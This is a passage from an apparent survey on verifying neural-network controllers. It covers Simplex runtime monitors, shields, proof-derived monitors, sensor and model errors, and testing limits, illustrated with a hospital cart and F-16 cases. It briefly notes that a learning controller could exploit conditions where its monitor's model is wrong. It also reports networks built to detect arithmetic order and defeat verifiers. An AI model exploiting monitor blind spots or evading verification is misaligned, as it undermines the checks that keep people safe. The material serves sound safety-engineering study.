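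Marabou can't reason about exponentials or unlimited time, and working through a network's weights by hand in Rocq would be impractical, so the researchers connected the two with a third tool, Vehicle. They wrote ψ once in Vehicle's language, and Vehicle translated it into questions for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. This avoids the risk of two people formalising the same property differently. Rocq's proof holds for any patient constants in the permitted range, while Marabou checks the network with particular constants filled in.

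Rocq accepts ψ as an axiom, so it doesn't check Marabou's work. If Marabou wrongly reported that ψ was proved, Rocq would still accept the final theorem. This is a real risk, because some tools gave wrong answers in the 2026 verification contest.

Errors can also enter through the numbers passed between the tools. Vehicle can't represent the exponentials exactly, so the researchers compute slightly higher or lower values outside Vehicle, intending to overestimate the peak. *Vancomycert* reverses which values should be higher and which lower. When kₑ is smaller than kₐ, both factors in the formula for C are positive, so a safe estimate must overestimate the difference between the exponentials, but the paper calls for underestimating it. If the specification follows the text, Marabou checks a peak that is slightly too small. The error would be tiny with accurate approximations, but no tool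 in the chain would report it.

Sirman and colleagues also treat the patient's temperature and white cell count as fixed at their starting values, because the limit concerns only the concentration. But both are inputs to the network and can change the dose, so the induction holds only if Marabou proves ψ for every temperature and cell count the patient might have later, not just those on admission.

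The theorem rules out overdoses but doesn't guarantee that the infection is treated. A network that never prescribed vancomycin would satisfy ψ for every patient. To exclude such a network, the researchers would need to add a second property with a lower limit on the concentration, and prove that their network can keep every patient's concentration between the two limits.

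## Can a monitor make an unverified controller safe?

To prove the vancomycin controller safe, Marabou had to check its network for every patient it might treat. A small program could instead check each dose when the network prescribes it. For the patient who could safely receive up to 800 milligrams, the program would reduce a prescription of 1,000 milligrams to 800. The Rocq proof still applies to the corrected doses, and nobody has to verify the network.

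This is an example of runtime assurance, the approach that Sifakis and Harel favour for hazards that engineers can't foresee.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 1997. An untrusted controller normally runs the plant, but a monitor can hand control to a fallback controller simple enough to verify. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in model cars, pacemakers and aircraft.

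The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent a collision. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore distinguishes the safe region, which excludes collisions, from a smaller *recovery region*, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system in the safe region.

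*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple algorithm for the monitor. In each period, the monitor uses the plant's equation to predict where the untrusted controller's command would lead. If the predicted state is in the recovery region, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it uses the fallback's command, which also keeps the system in the recovery region, so a system that starts there never leaves. This proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating it.

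### When the monitor has to take over

Suppose a learned controller sets the hospital cart's acceleration every half second, anywhere from braking at 1 metre per second squared to accelerating at the same rate. By condition C from the envelope proof, a cart moving at v metres per second may accelerate fully only if at least v²/2 + v + 0.25 metres are free. Other commands need less room. At 2 metres per second, the distances are:

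| Command for the next half second | Distance covered | Speed reached | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate fully | 1.125 m | 2.5 m/s | 3.125 m | 4.25 m |
| Hold speed | 1 m | 2 m/s | 2 m | 3 m |
| Brake fully | 0.875 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 2 m |

A monitor that doesn't check the command must allow for full acceleration, so it lets the learned controller act only if 4.25 metres are free. Hobbs and colleagues' algorithm checks the command, so with 3.5 metres free it would reject full acceleration but let the cart hold its speed.

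### Finding a fallback

The cart's fallback is to stop. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, but it can circle in a safe place, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The recovery region for such machines is often too hard to describe with a formula, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state. If the simulated run avoids every forbidden state and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe, the predicted state is in the recovery region. This takes one simulation per period, but longer simulations are more sensitive to small errors in the model.

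*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces even the fallback's advance proof with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work because the fallback proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and the monitor stores the plan if it passes the check. If a later plan fails, the system carries out the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

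*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the untrusted controller, a crash could stop all three at once, so *S3A* moves the monitor and the fallback to a separate chip.

### Monitors in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

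Auto GCAS predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system starts the manoeuvre at the last moment that still prevents a crash. In tests that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since 2014.

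The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when the pilots felt they had to, then used the results to make the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

A sudden switch between controllers can be unpleasant and can wear out equipment. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands instead:

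command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · fallback, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback path, and β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If β is 2, a margin of 1 gives the pilot's command a weight of about 86 per cent. As the margin falls to zero, the fallback takes over completely.

They tested this on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. They report that all 14 tests succeeded. But when they limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. In their model, the load follows the command without overshooting, so keeping the command within the limits provably keeps the load within them too, but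 the real aircraft responded with a delay. Such a small, brief excess is harmless, but it shows that a guarantee proved for the model may not hold for the real aircraft.

Both systems supervised human pilots. They are good evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft, but they don't show how well a monitor works when a neural network is flying.

### Shields

Some safety requirements depend on past events as well as the present state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles these with a *shield*, a monitor that a program computes from a game, as in synthesis. The engineer supplies a safety property in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. The program finds the game's winning region, and the shield blocks exactly those actions that could lead out of it.

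One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres might flow in before the valve can close. Computing this restriction requires solving a game with 602 states.

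Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, that action could lead to a violation that the agent's later actions cannot rule out.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If it replaces the action, the engineer can penalise the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case the agent has no reason to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Either way, the shield must stay on after training, because even a penalised agent may still choose unsafe actions.

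They compared training with and without shields on several simulated tasks:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | Violations during training; large penalties for unsafe actions kept it from reaching the highest reward | No violations; faster learning and the highest reward |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Violations during training | No violations; only one version found the best path |
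| Car driving round a block | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes; faster learning |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | No difference in performance | No violations |
| Water tank | Reached the best policy | Reached it much sooner |

Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. The results suggest that safety need not reduce reward, and that an agent can learn faster if it spends less time on actions that end badly. But these tasks are small, and the grid shields used exact models of their environments. The comparison also consists mostly of learning curves for reward, without counts of the violations each shield prevented.

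On a slippery floor, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. For a grid world with lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a shield based on the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava and a threshold for acceptable risk. In a second grid world, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible. The experiments compare several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs of each. According to the paper, the shield lets the agent learn its task instead of discovering by trial and error how to avoid the adversary.

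A threshold on single actions doesn't limit the total risk. If each step along the edge has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip and the shield allows that risk, an agent that takes 100 such steps has about a 63 per cent chance of slipping. The software also generates the shield's model from the simulated environment, so the user doesn't have to write one, but a real hospital corridor has no equivalent source for an exact model.

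### Monitors derived from a proof

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has a guarantee only for environments that fit its model, so it stops blocking anything if the environment does something the model excludes. ModelPlex, which Platzer describes, checks during operation whether the model still fits. It takes a safety formula proved in differential dynamic logic and derives from the model a condition on successive measurements. It also produces a proof that the real system is safe as long as its measurements satisfy this condition.

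For the cart, let x and v be the distance and speed at one decision, and x⁺ and v⁺ the values at the next. A step with full acceleration fits the model if

C holds for x and v, 0 ≤ v⁺ − v ≤ 0.5, and x − x⁺ = ((v⁺)² − v²)/2.

The first part checks that the cart was allowed to accelerate. The second uses the gain in speed to check that it accelerated for at most half a second, since at 1 metre per second squared the gain in metres per second equals the time in seconds. The third checks that the cart travelled the distance the model predicts. Real measurements never satisfy an equation exactly, so a usable model must allow a range of values.

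Suppose a wet floor reduces the cart's braking to 0.8 metres per second squared. After braking from 2 metres per second for half a second, the cart is moving at 1.6 metres per second and has covered 0.9 metres. In the model, slowing to that speed takes only 0.72 metres, so the monitor detects the mismatch, but this may be too late. If the cart had 4.25 metres free and first accelerated for half a second, it needs about 5.03 metres in total to stop and crosses the line at 1.1 metres per second. The engineer should therefore use the weakest braking the cart might have when deriving C.

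A related tool, VeriPhy, turns the proved model into machine code, and a chain of proofs shows that the code keeps the model's safety property. The resulting program accepts commands from an unverified controller only if they pass the monitor's check.

Nathan Fulton and Platzer used these monitors during reinforcement learning in a method called *justified speculative control* (2018). As long as the measurements fit the model, the agent experiments only with actions that the proof allows. The monitor also shows immediately which action was unsafe, whereas an agent that learns from collisions has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the crash.

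If the measurements stop fitting the model, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. The agent may then try other actions to get back to conditions that the model describes. A version of the monitor that measures how far reality departs from the model can guide the agent's learning. Platzer reports that agents recovered in experiments, but there is no proof that they always will.

A stronger guarantee is possible if engineers have several candidate models and at least one is right. The agent then takes only actions that every model's monitor allows. If the floor may be wet or dry, a cart moving at 2 metres per second may accelerate only if it has at least 5.03 metres of room, which is enough in both models. The cart can also brake briefly where there is plenty of room, find out which model fits, and discard the other.

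### Whether the learned part still matters

Hobbs and colleagues state that a properly assured monitor keeps the system safe whatever controller it supervises. They also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller. Both statements can be true because the first is about a model of the system, and real machines deviate from their models.

Some deviations only require a larger margin. If the cart's sensors may understate its speed by 0.2 metres per second and overstate the free distance by 0.3 metres, the monitor must require 5.17 metres instead of 4.25 when the measured speed is 2 metres per second. A larger margin can't help if the camera fails to detect a person.

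The fallback may also be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may fly into forbidden airspace, and a cart that stops may block a fire exit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, even if that violates another boundary.

Because a rescue can fail, the accident rate depends on how often the learned controller needs rescuing. Suppose one in every 1,000 rescues fails. A controller that needs rescuing once a week then causes an accident about every 19 years, while one that needs it ten times an hour causes an accident about every 100 hours. Auto GCAS's record of 1,670 recoveries can't rule out a failure rate this high. Even if the recoveries were independent, the record would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in 560.

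Trained pilots rarely need Auto GCAS, but a network may need its monitor constantly, especially during training. A learner could also make failures more likely by seeking out conditions in which the monitor's model is wrong. If driving fast earns a higher reward and the monitor underestimates the braking distance on wet floors, the learner's reward gives it no incentive to slow down there. So even though the monitor lets a proof about the model hold whatever the learned controller does, the controller can still affect the accident rate in the hospital.

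### Safe but stuck

A monitor that enforces only safety can keep the agent from its goal. Suppose the cart is 4.2 metres from its stopping line, moving at 2 metres per second, and its learned controller always commands full acceleration. The monitor brakes whenever C fails and returns control as soon as C holds:

| Time | Distance to the line | Speed | Next half second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.2 m | 2 m/s | Brakes |
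| 0.5 s | 3.325 m | 1.5 m/s | Accelerates |
| 1 s | 2.45 m | 2 m/s | Brakes |
| 1.5 s | 1.575 m | 1.5 m/s | Brakes |
| 2 s | 0.95 m | 1 m/s | Brakes |
| 2.5 s | 0.575 m | 0.5 m/s | Brakes |
| 3 s | 0.45 m | 0 m/s | Accelerates |
| 3.5 s | 0.325 m | 0.5 m/s | Brakes |
| 4 s | 0.2 m | 0 m/s | Stays where it is |

A stationary cart may accelerate fully only if it is at least 0.25 metres from the line, so this one stays 0.2 metres away and never gets within the required 0.1 metres. A better controller could accelerate at 0.6 metres per second squared for half a second and then brake, which would move the cart 0.12 metres and bring it close enough. But a monitor that assumes full acceleration would block this command too.

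Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a similar problem in a driverless car that stuttered in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the stuttering to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths, so engineers may be able to fix such a failure without weakening the safety system.

Some newer designs try to intervene less. For example, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex passes some information from the trusted controller to the untrusted one to avoid unnecessary handovers. This makes the agent more likely to reach its goal but doesn't guarantee that it will.

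A shield that blocks every action that would put the dock out of reach is also not enough, because the cart could keep the dock within reach and wait forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu that could avoid this. A program first computes a strategy that meets the temporal-logic specification but leaves some choices open, and learning then selects the ones with the lowest penalty. If the specification includes reaching the dock, every choice left open must also ensure that the system reaches it. However, the method doesn't work with function approximation, including neural networks.

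Another solution is to set a deadline, which turns arrival into a safety property that an ordinary shield can enforce. Suppose the person never blocks cell 2 for more than five of the cart's turns in a row. From cell 0, the cart can always reach the dock within eight turns: one to reach cell 1, up to five to wait, and two to drive through. With a deadline of 20 turns, the shield can let the learned controller wait in cell 0 for 12 turns and then allow it only to drive on. This requires a stronger assumption than the cell being free again and again, because that alone doesn't limit how long the person stays.

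A Simplex monitor can enforce the same deadline if its fallback can finish the delivery instead of only stopping. Engineers then have to verify a second controller that can do the whole job, though it may be slower than the learned one.

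## Where do the guarantees stop holding?

In the proofs so far, the hospital cart's controller receives the correct distance x to the stopping line, but a real cart has to measure it. Suppose the sensor's error e can be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 metres. The controller then receives x + e and outputs u = 0.5 ReLU(x + e). At x = 0.1, the sensor may report 0.3, and the cart then moves 0.15 metres, past the line to x = −0.05. If the error persists, the cart moves further forward at each step and can end up almost 0.2 metres past the line.

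An engineer can restore safety by subtracting 0.2 from every reading. The corrected reading is never higher than the true distance, so the cart never moves more than half the distance and the earlier proof applies again. But the corrected reading may now be 0.4 metres too low. If it always is, then

x' = x − 0.5(x − 0.4) = 0.5x + 0.2.

The cart goes from 2 metres to 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 metres, and approaches 0.4 without reaching it. It is safe but never comes within the required 0.1 metres.

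If the error changes from step to step, the cart may avoid stalling, because some readings will be high enough to move it on. But a badly calibrated sensor can give the same error every time, and a guarantee has to cover that case too. If the error can be as large as E, subtracting E from the readings lets the cart stall at a distance of about 2E. To guarantee arrival within 0.1 metres, E must therefore be below 0.05 metres, and somebody has to show that the real sensor is that accurate.

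### Putting a camera into the proof

Such a bound is much harder to find when the sensor is a camera with a neural network behind it. Researchers often study this problem on aircraft that steer themselves along a runway or taxiway. In an experimental system developed by Boeing, a network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Proving that the aircraft stays on the pavement requires knowing which images the camera could produce at each position, and nobody has an equation for that.

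Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network, a *generator*, to stand in for the camera. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. It outputs an image, which goes into the controller's network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so an existing verifier can bound its output. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could move to from each one.

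The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The closed loop therefore has both a safety and a liveness guarantee, even though its controller works from images.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. It produced odd-looking images when its two extra input numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8 before running the proof. They also measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check showed that a rival generator had lost large parts of the centre line. But the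 check can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

The verified network was also much simpler than Boeing's. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images had 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and the researchers shrank them to 8 × 16 grey pixels to make the proof tractable. The safety property was weaker too. It allows the aircraft to be up to 10 metres from the centre line, whereas *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as 1.5 metres.

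A geometric model of the camera can sometimes replace the generator. For aircraft landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the equations of a perspective camera to calculate the network's input from the aircraft's position. This avoids errors from what a generator has failed to learn, but it requires a scene simple enough to describe with geometry.

A newer generator makes the assumption about images easier to check. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the unexplained extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every lighting condition in that range, and an engineer can compare the range with conditions on the road. The generator also reproduced images it hadn't seen in training more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as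 many parameters.

They tested their verification procedure on a car that has to brake in an emergency. With an older generator and grey images, they settled every starting state, including the 38 per cent that the best previous verifier had left undecided. With colour images and their own generator, they settled over 80 per cent of the starting states. The settled states include those from which they found a crash, so these figures don't measure how often the car is safe. The training images again came from a simulator.

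### Bounding the errors instead

Another approach describes only the errors in the network's estimates, without the images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts by letting TaxiNet's estimates take any value, whatever the aircraft's true position. The aim is to find an assumption about the estimates under which the rest of the system is safe. Engineers must then find out how well the network meets it.

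Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and counted how often TaxiNet confused one band with another on 11,108 images. For example, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 67.5 per cent of the images in which the aircraft was heading straight. These frequencies replace both the camera and the network in a model for PRISM, which computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. The size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network, so a 30-step calculation took less than 0.1 seconds, although TaxiNet has 24 layers.

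The resulting probabilities depend heavily on the sample. In the 398 images where the aircraft was far to the left, TaxiNet never placed it on the right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. But at 95 per cent confidence, the sample is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 130. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals, but these too left out unobserved mistakes, and within two hours they could be computed only for runs of up to four steps. The model also assumes that successive errors are independent, which camera errors usually aren't.

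*Conformal prediction* gives an error bound that holds with at least a chosen probability. The engineer records the network's errors in N test cases and sorts them by size. The next error is at most the kth smallest with probability at least 1 − α, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the 95th smallest error is a 95 per cent bound. The method needs no knowledge of how the network works, but the new case must be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among them. If the engineer records errors in daylight and the cart drives at night, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee does not hold.

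Successive errors in one drive aren't exchangeable, because each image resembles the one before. Engineers can instead compare whole drives. A simple method bounds the error at each step separately and adds up the chances of failure. For 95 per cent confidence over 50 steps, each step's bound must hold with probability 99.9 per cent, which takes at least 999 recorded drives. The resulting bounds are so loose that the reachable sets computed from them may be useless.

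In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds by dividing the system's states into regions with separate bounds, since images may blur at high speed and laser beams may reflect badly at particular angles. They tested this on a simple simulated car with a camera and on a model racing car with lidar. In both cases, the reachable sets were much smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds varied only with time.

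The same idea can keep the cart from stalling too far from the line. Suppose its sensor is wrong by up to 0.2 metres when the line is more than 1 metre away, but by at most 0.04 metres when it is closer. A reading of 0.8 metres or less then means that the cart is within 1 metre, so the controller can subtract 0.04 metres from those readings and 0.2 metres from higher ones. It still never moves the cart too far, and the cart now stalls at most 0.08 metres from the line, which is close enough. If the two error bounds come from conformal prediction, though, the guarantee that the cart arrives holds only with the chosen probability.

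Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the error in the estimated state can take any value up to a bound at every moment. Working backwards from the edge of the runway, they compute all the states from which such errors could take a taxiing aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. They took the bound from errors on simulated test images. With a bound wide enough to contain 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, an aircraft starting on the centre line was safe. At 99.7 per cent it wasn't, but changing the two numbers in the steering rule made it safe again.

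After unit conversion, this steering rule is the one that Katz and colleagues had verified. The networks that estimate position may differ, but the two results could disagree even if the networks were the same. The 2021 proof allows only errors that the generator's images can cause, while Lin and colleagues allow any sequence of errors within the bound, including sequences that no real camera would produce. Their guarantee also excludes the remaining 0.32 per cent of errors. If errors are independent and there is one image per second, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one of these errors. The guarantee wouldn't cover those runs, though they needn't end in an accident.

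### When the machine differs from its model

Errors in the plant's equation can be harder to notice, because a model may predict well until some condition changes. The modified F-16 exceeded its load limits because of a delay that its model left out.

A delay can be worse for the cart. Suppose each reading reaches the controller one step late. The cart starts 2 metres from the line and moves to 1 metre. The controller still has the reading of 2 metres, so it moves the cart another metre, to the line. It then acts on the reading of 1 metre and moves the cart half a metre past the line. The cart's safety margin for a faulty motor doesn't cover a late reading.

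Discovering the delay is hard, but once the engineer knows about it, the proof is easy to repair. Suppose retraining reduces the network's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. The next distance is then the present one minus a quarter of the previous one. If the present distance is at least half the previous one, a quarter of the previous distance is at most half the present one, so the next distance is at least half the present one. The first step leaves three quarters of the distance, so the condition holds there and at every later step. The cart therefore never crosses the line, and from 2 metres it arrives in seven steps instead of five.

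*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), by Leahy, Asgari and other members of an IEEE working group, identifies as an open problem how to tell whether a machine has left the conditions it was designed for or has an incorrect model of them. Suppose a cart brakes more weakly on a wet floor than its proof assumes. If the cart was never meant to drive on wet floors, it can leave the wet area. If wet floors were among the permitted conditions, the assumed braking rate is wrong and the proof is unreliable throughout the building. A monitor that detects weak braking also can't determine by itself whether the cart should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only where there is less danger.

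### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Graphics processors often change the order of additions to save time, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

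*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a malicious designer could use floating-point rounding errors to invalidate a proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because it gives reliable bounds on the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and the computer running the network produces a slightly different output.

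Ladner and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when organising the 2026 verification contest. Previous contests had accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by an amount within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The organisers now require the input to meet the conditions exactly, and they recompute the output with one fixed version of one program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that how a borderline case is classified still depends on which program runs the network.

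Rounding seems a smaller danger than bad sensing for networks produced by ordinary training. The misleading networks were built deliberately, and an engineer can usually allow for rounding by proving the property with some margin. The cart needs no margin, because halving a number is exact in binary arithmetic unless the number is extremely small. The danger is greater if the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

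The 2020 paper suggests modelling rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. The first option takes a lot of computation, and Szász and colleagues argue that covering the behaviour of real machines is significantly harder than bounding exact outputs.

A machine-checkable proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. The verifier records each step of the proof, and a small separate program checks the record. For the two-neuron controller, the record could contain the linear bound that proves u ≤ 1, and the checker would repeat that calculation in exact fractions. But the proof still applies only to exact arithmetic unless it also models the rounding on the machine that runs the network.

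### Networks that keep learning

A proof about a network covers one set of weights, so it may not hold after further training. If training raises the weight in the cart's controller to 1.1, the cart crosses the line by 0.2 metres on its first step from 2 metres. The controller is safe with any weight from 0 to 1, because the next distance is then between 0 and the current distance x. An engineer can therefore prove safety for that whole range and let the cart learn within it. In a network with thousands of weights, the range a verifier can handle may be too narrow to allow useful learning.

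When a learned controller changes, somebody usually has to repeat the proof. For a rover whose network imitates a conventional planner, Lin and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on a fast graphics processor to bound the network's output over a grid of 100 million points. A robot could do this overnight, but not after every update while it drives. Envelope proofs reduce this work, but somebody still has to check each new network.

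Retraining the controller can also invalidate evidence about other parts of the system. Geng and colleagues record perception errors on drives with a fixed controller. A new controller may drive faster or take other routes, and so encounter situations where the camera performs worse. The recorded errors are then no longer exchangeable with the new ones, even if the camera and its network haven't changed.

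Leahy and colleagues want a learning system to assess whether a change has weakened its original verification and, if so, to warn its users. More ambitiously, the system could run new simulations or tests and update the verification. They point out that someone would then have to verify the part of the system that does this.

### Small networks and large robots

The networks in closed-loop proofs are tiny by current standards. In one comparison of verification methods, Lin and colleagues used a rover controller with two layers of 128 neurons and about 17,000 parameters. OpenVLA, a robot policy released in 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 400,000 times as many. The contest's proofs about VGG16 aren't closed-loop proofs, because they involve no motion.

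Besides size, another obstacle is specifying which inputs to check. The rover's controller has three inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can easily state the region to check. A policy that follows written instructions accepts any sentence, and nobody has a precise description of the sentences and scenes it should handle.

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to apply formal methods to learned policies. They observe that people want more confidence in robots that work in homes and hospitals, but that the growing complexity that makes such robots possible also makes confidence harder to achieve. One response is to specify the task in temporal logic during training, which gives an exact and readable description of the goal. But an engineer still can't tell by reading the weights whether the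 policy meets that goal.

The 2026 braking study makes a different part of the loop interpretable, the inputs to the generator. Because these inputs are physical quantities, Akinwande and colleagues can state the conditions that a proof covers, but the controller remains as opaque as before. If researchers could also identify quantities inside a policy, such as its estimate of the distance to a person, engineers could check those quantities separately. As with a knowledge base, engineers would still have to show that the policy's actions depend on those quantities.

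### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If a policy is too large to verify, its developers can use tests to try to show that it rarely fails. Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a rate of around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which he considers impossible to achieve with current AI components. Even if a component were that reliable, it would be very hard to show this by testing.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent, which requires

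T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

For r = 10⁻⁸, T is about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 carts running day and night would need 34 years without a failure. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. If the makers update the network during that time, the earlier hours no longer count in full.

Less demanding safety targets are still awkward to test. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Demonstrating this takes about 3 million hours of driving, during which people share the road with vehicles not yet shown to be safe.

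Engineers usually avoid this by setting separate targets for the parts. If the cart's controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one in 10,000 of these mistakes, the accident rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. About 30,000 hours of driving and 30,000 deliberately provoked mistakes, all without a failure, would support the two figures. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the parts fail independently. If fog blinds both cameras during one in every 1,000 of these mistakes, the accident rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target.

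Simulation can produce the hours more quickly, but the result depends on the simulator. Random tests may also miss rare combinations. Lin and colleagues tested the planner that the rover's network imitates by simulating 10,000 runs with random sensing errors from every state on a grid. These runs missed many of the states that their worst-case analysis showed to be unsafe. Some of the missed failures may require sequences of errors too unlikely to matter in practice, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rover would be. In the braking study, by contrast, random sampling found most of the failing runs. Testing is a good way to find common failures, but a test that finds no failures shows only that failures are fairly rare.

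### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to base the safety of AI systems in general on proofs of the kind this subject offers for small controllers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- A *world model* describes the dynamics of the system's environment and all future effects that matter for safety.
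- A *safety specification* states the property that the system must have.
- A *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The assurance may be weaker than an outright proof.

The cart's proof already has this form. Its world model consists of the equation for the distance and the assumed sensor error, and its specification forbids crossing the line. To account for uncertainty about the world, the proposal lets engineers use several models or a probability distribution over models. A model needs to describe only what is relevant to the specification, and where possible it should overstate what might go wrong. For example, an engineer might assume the weakest braking the cart could have.

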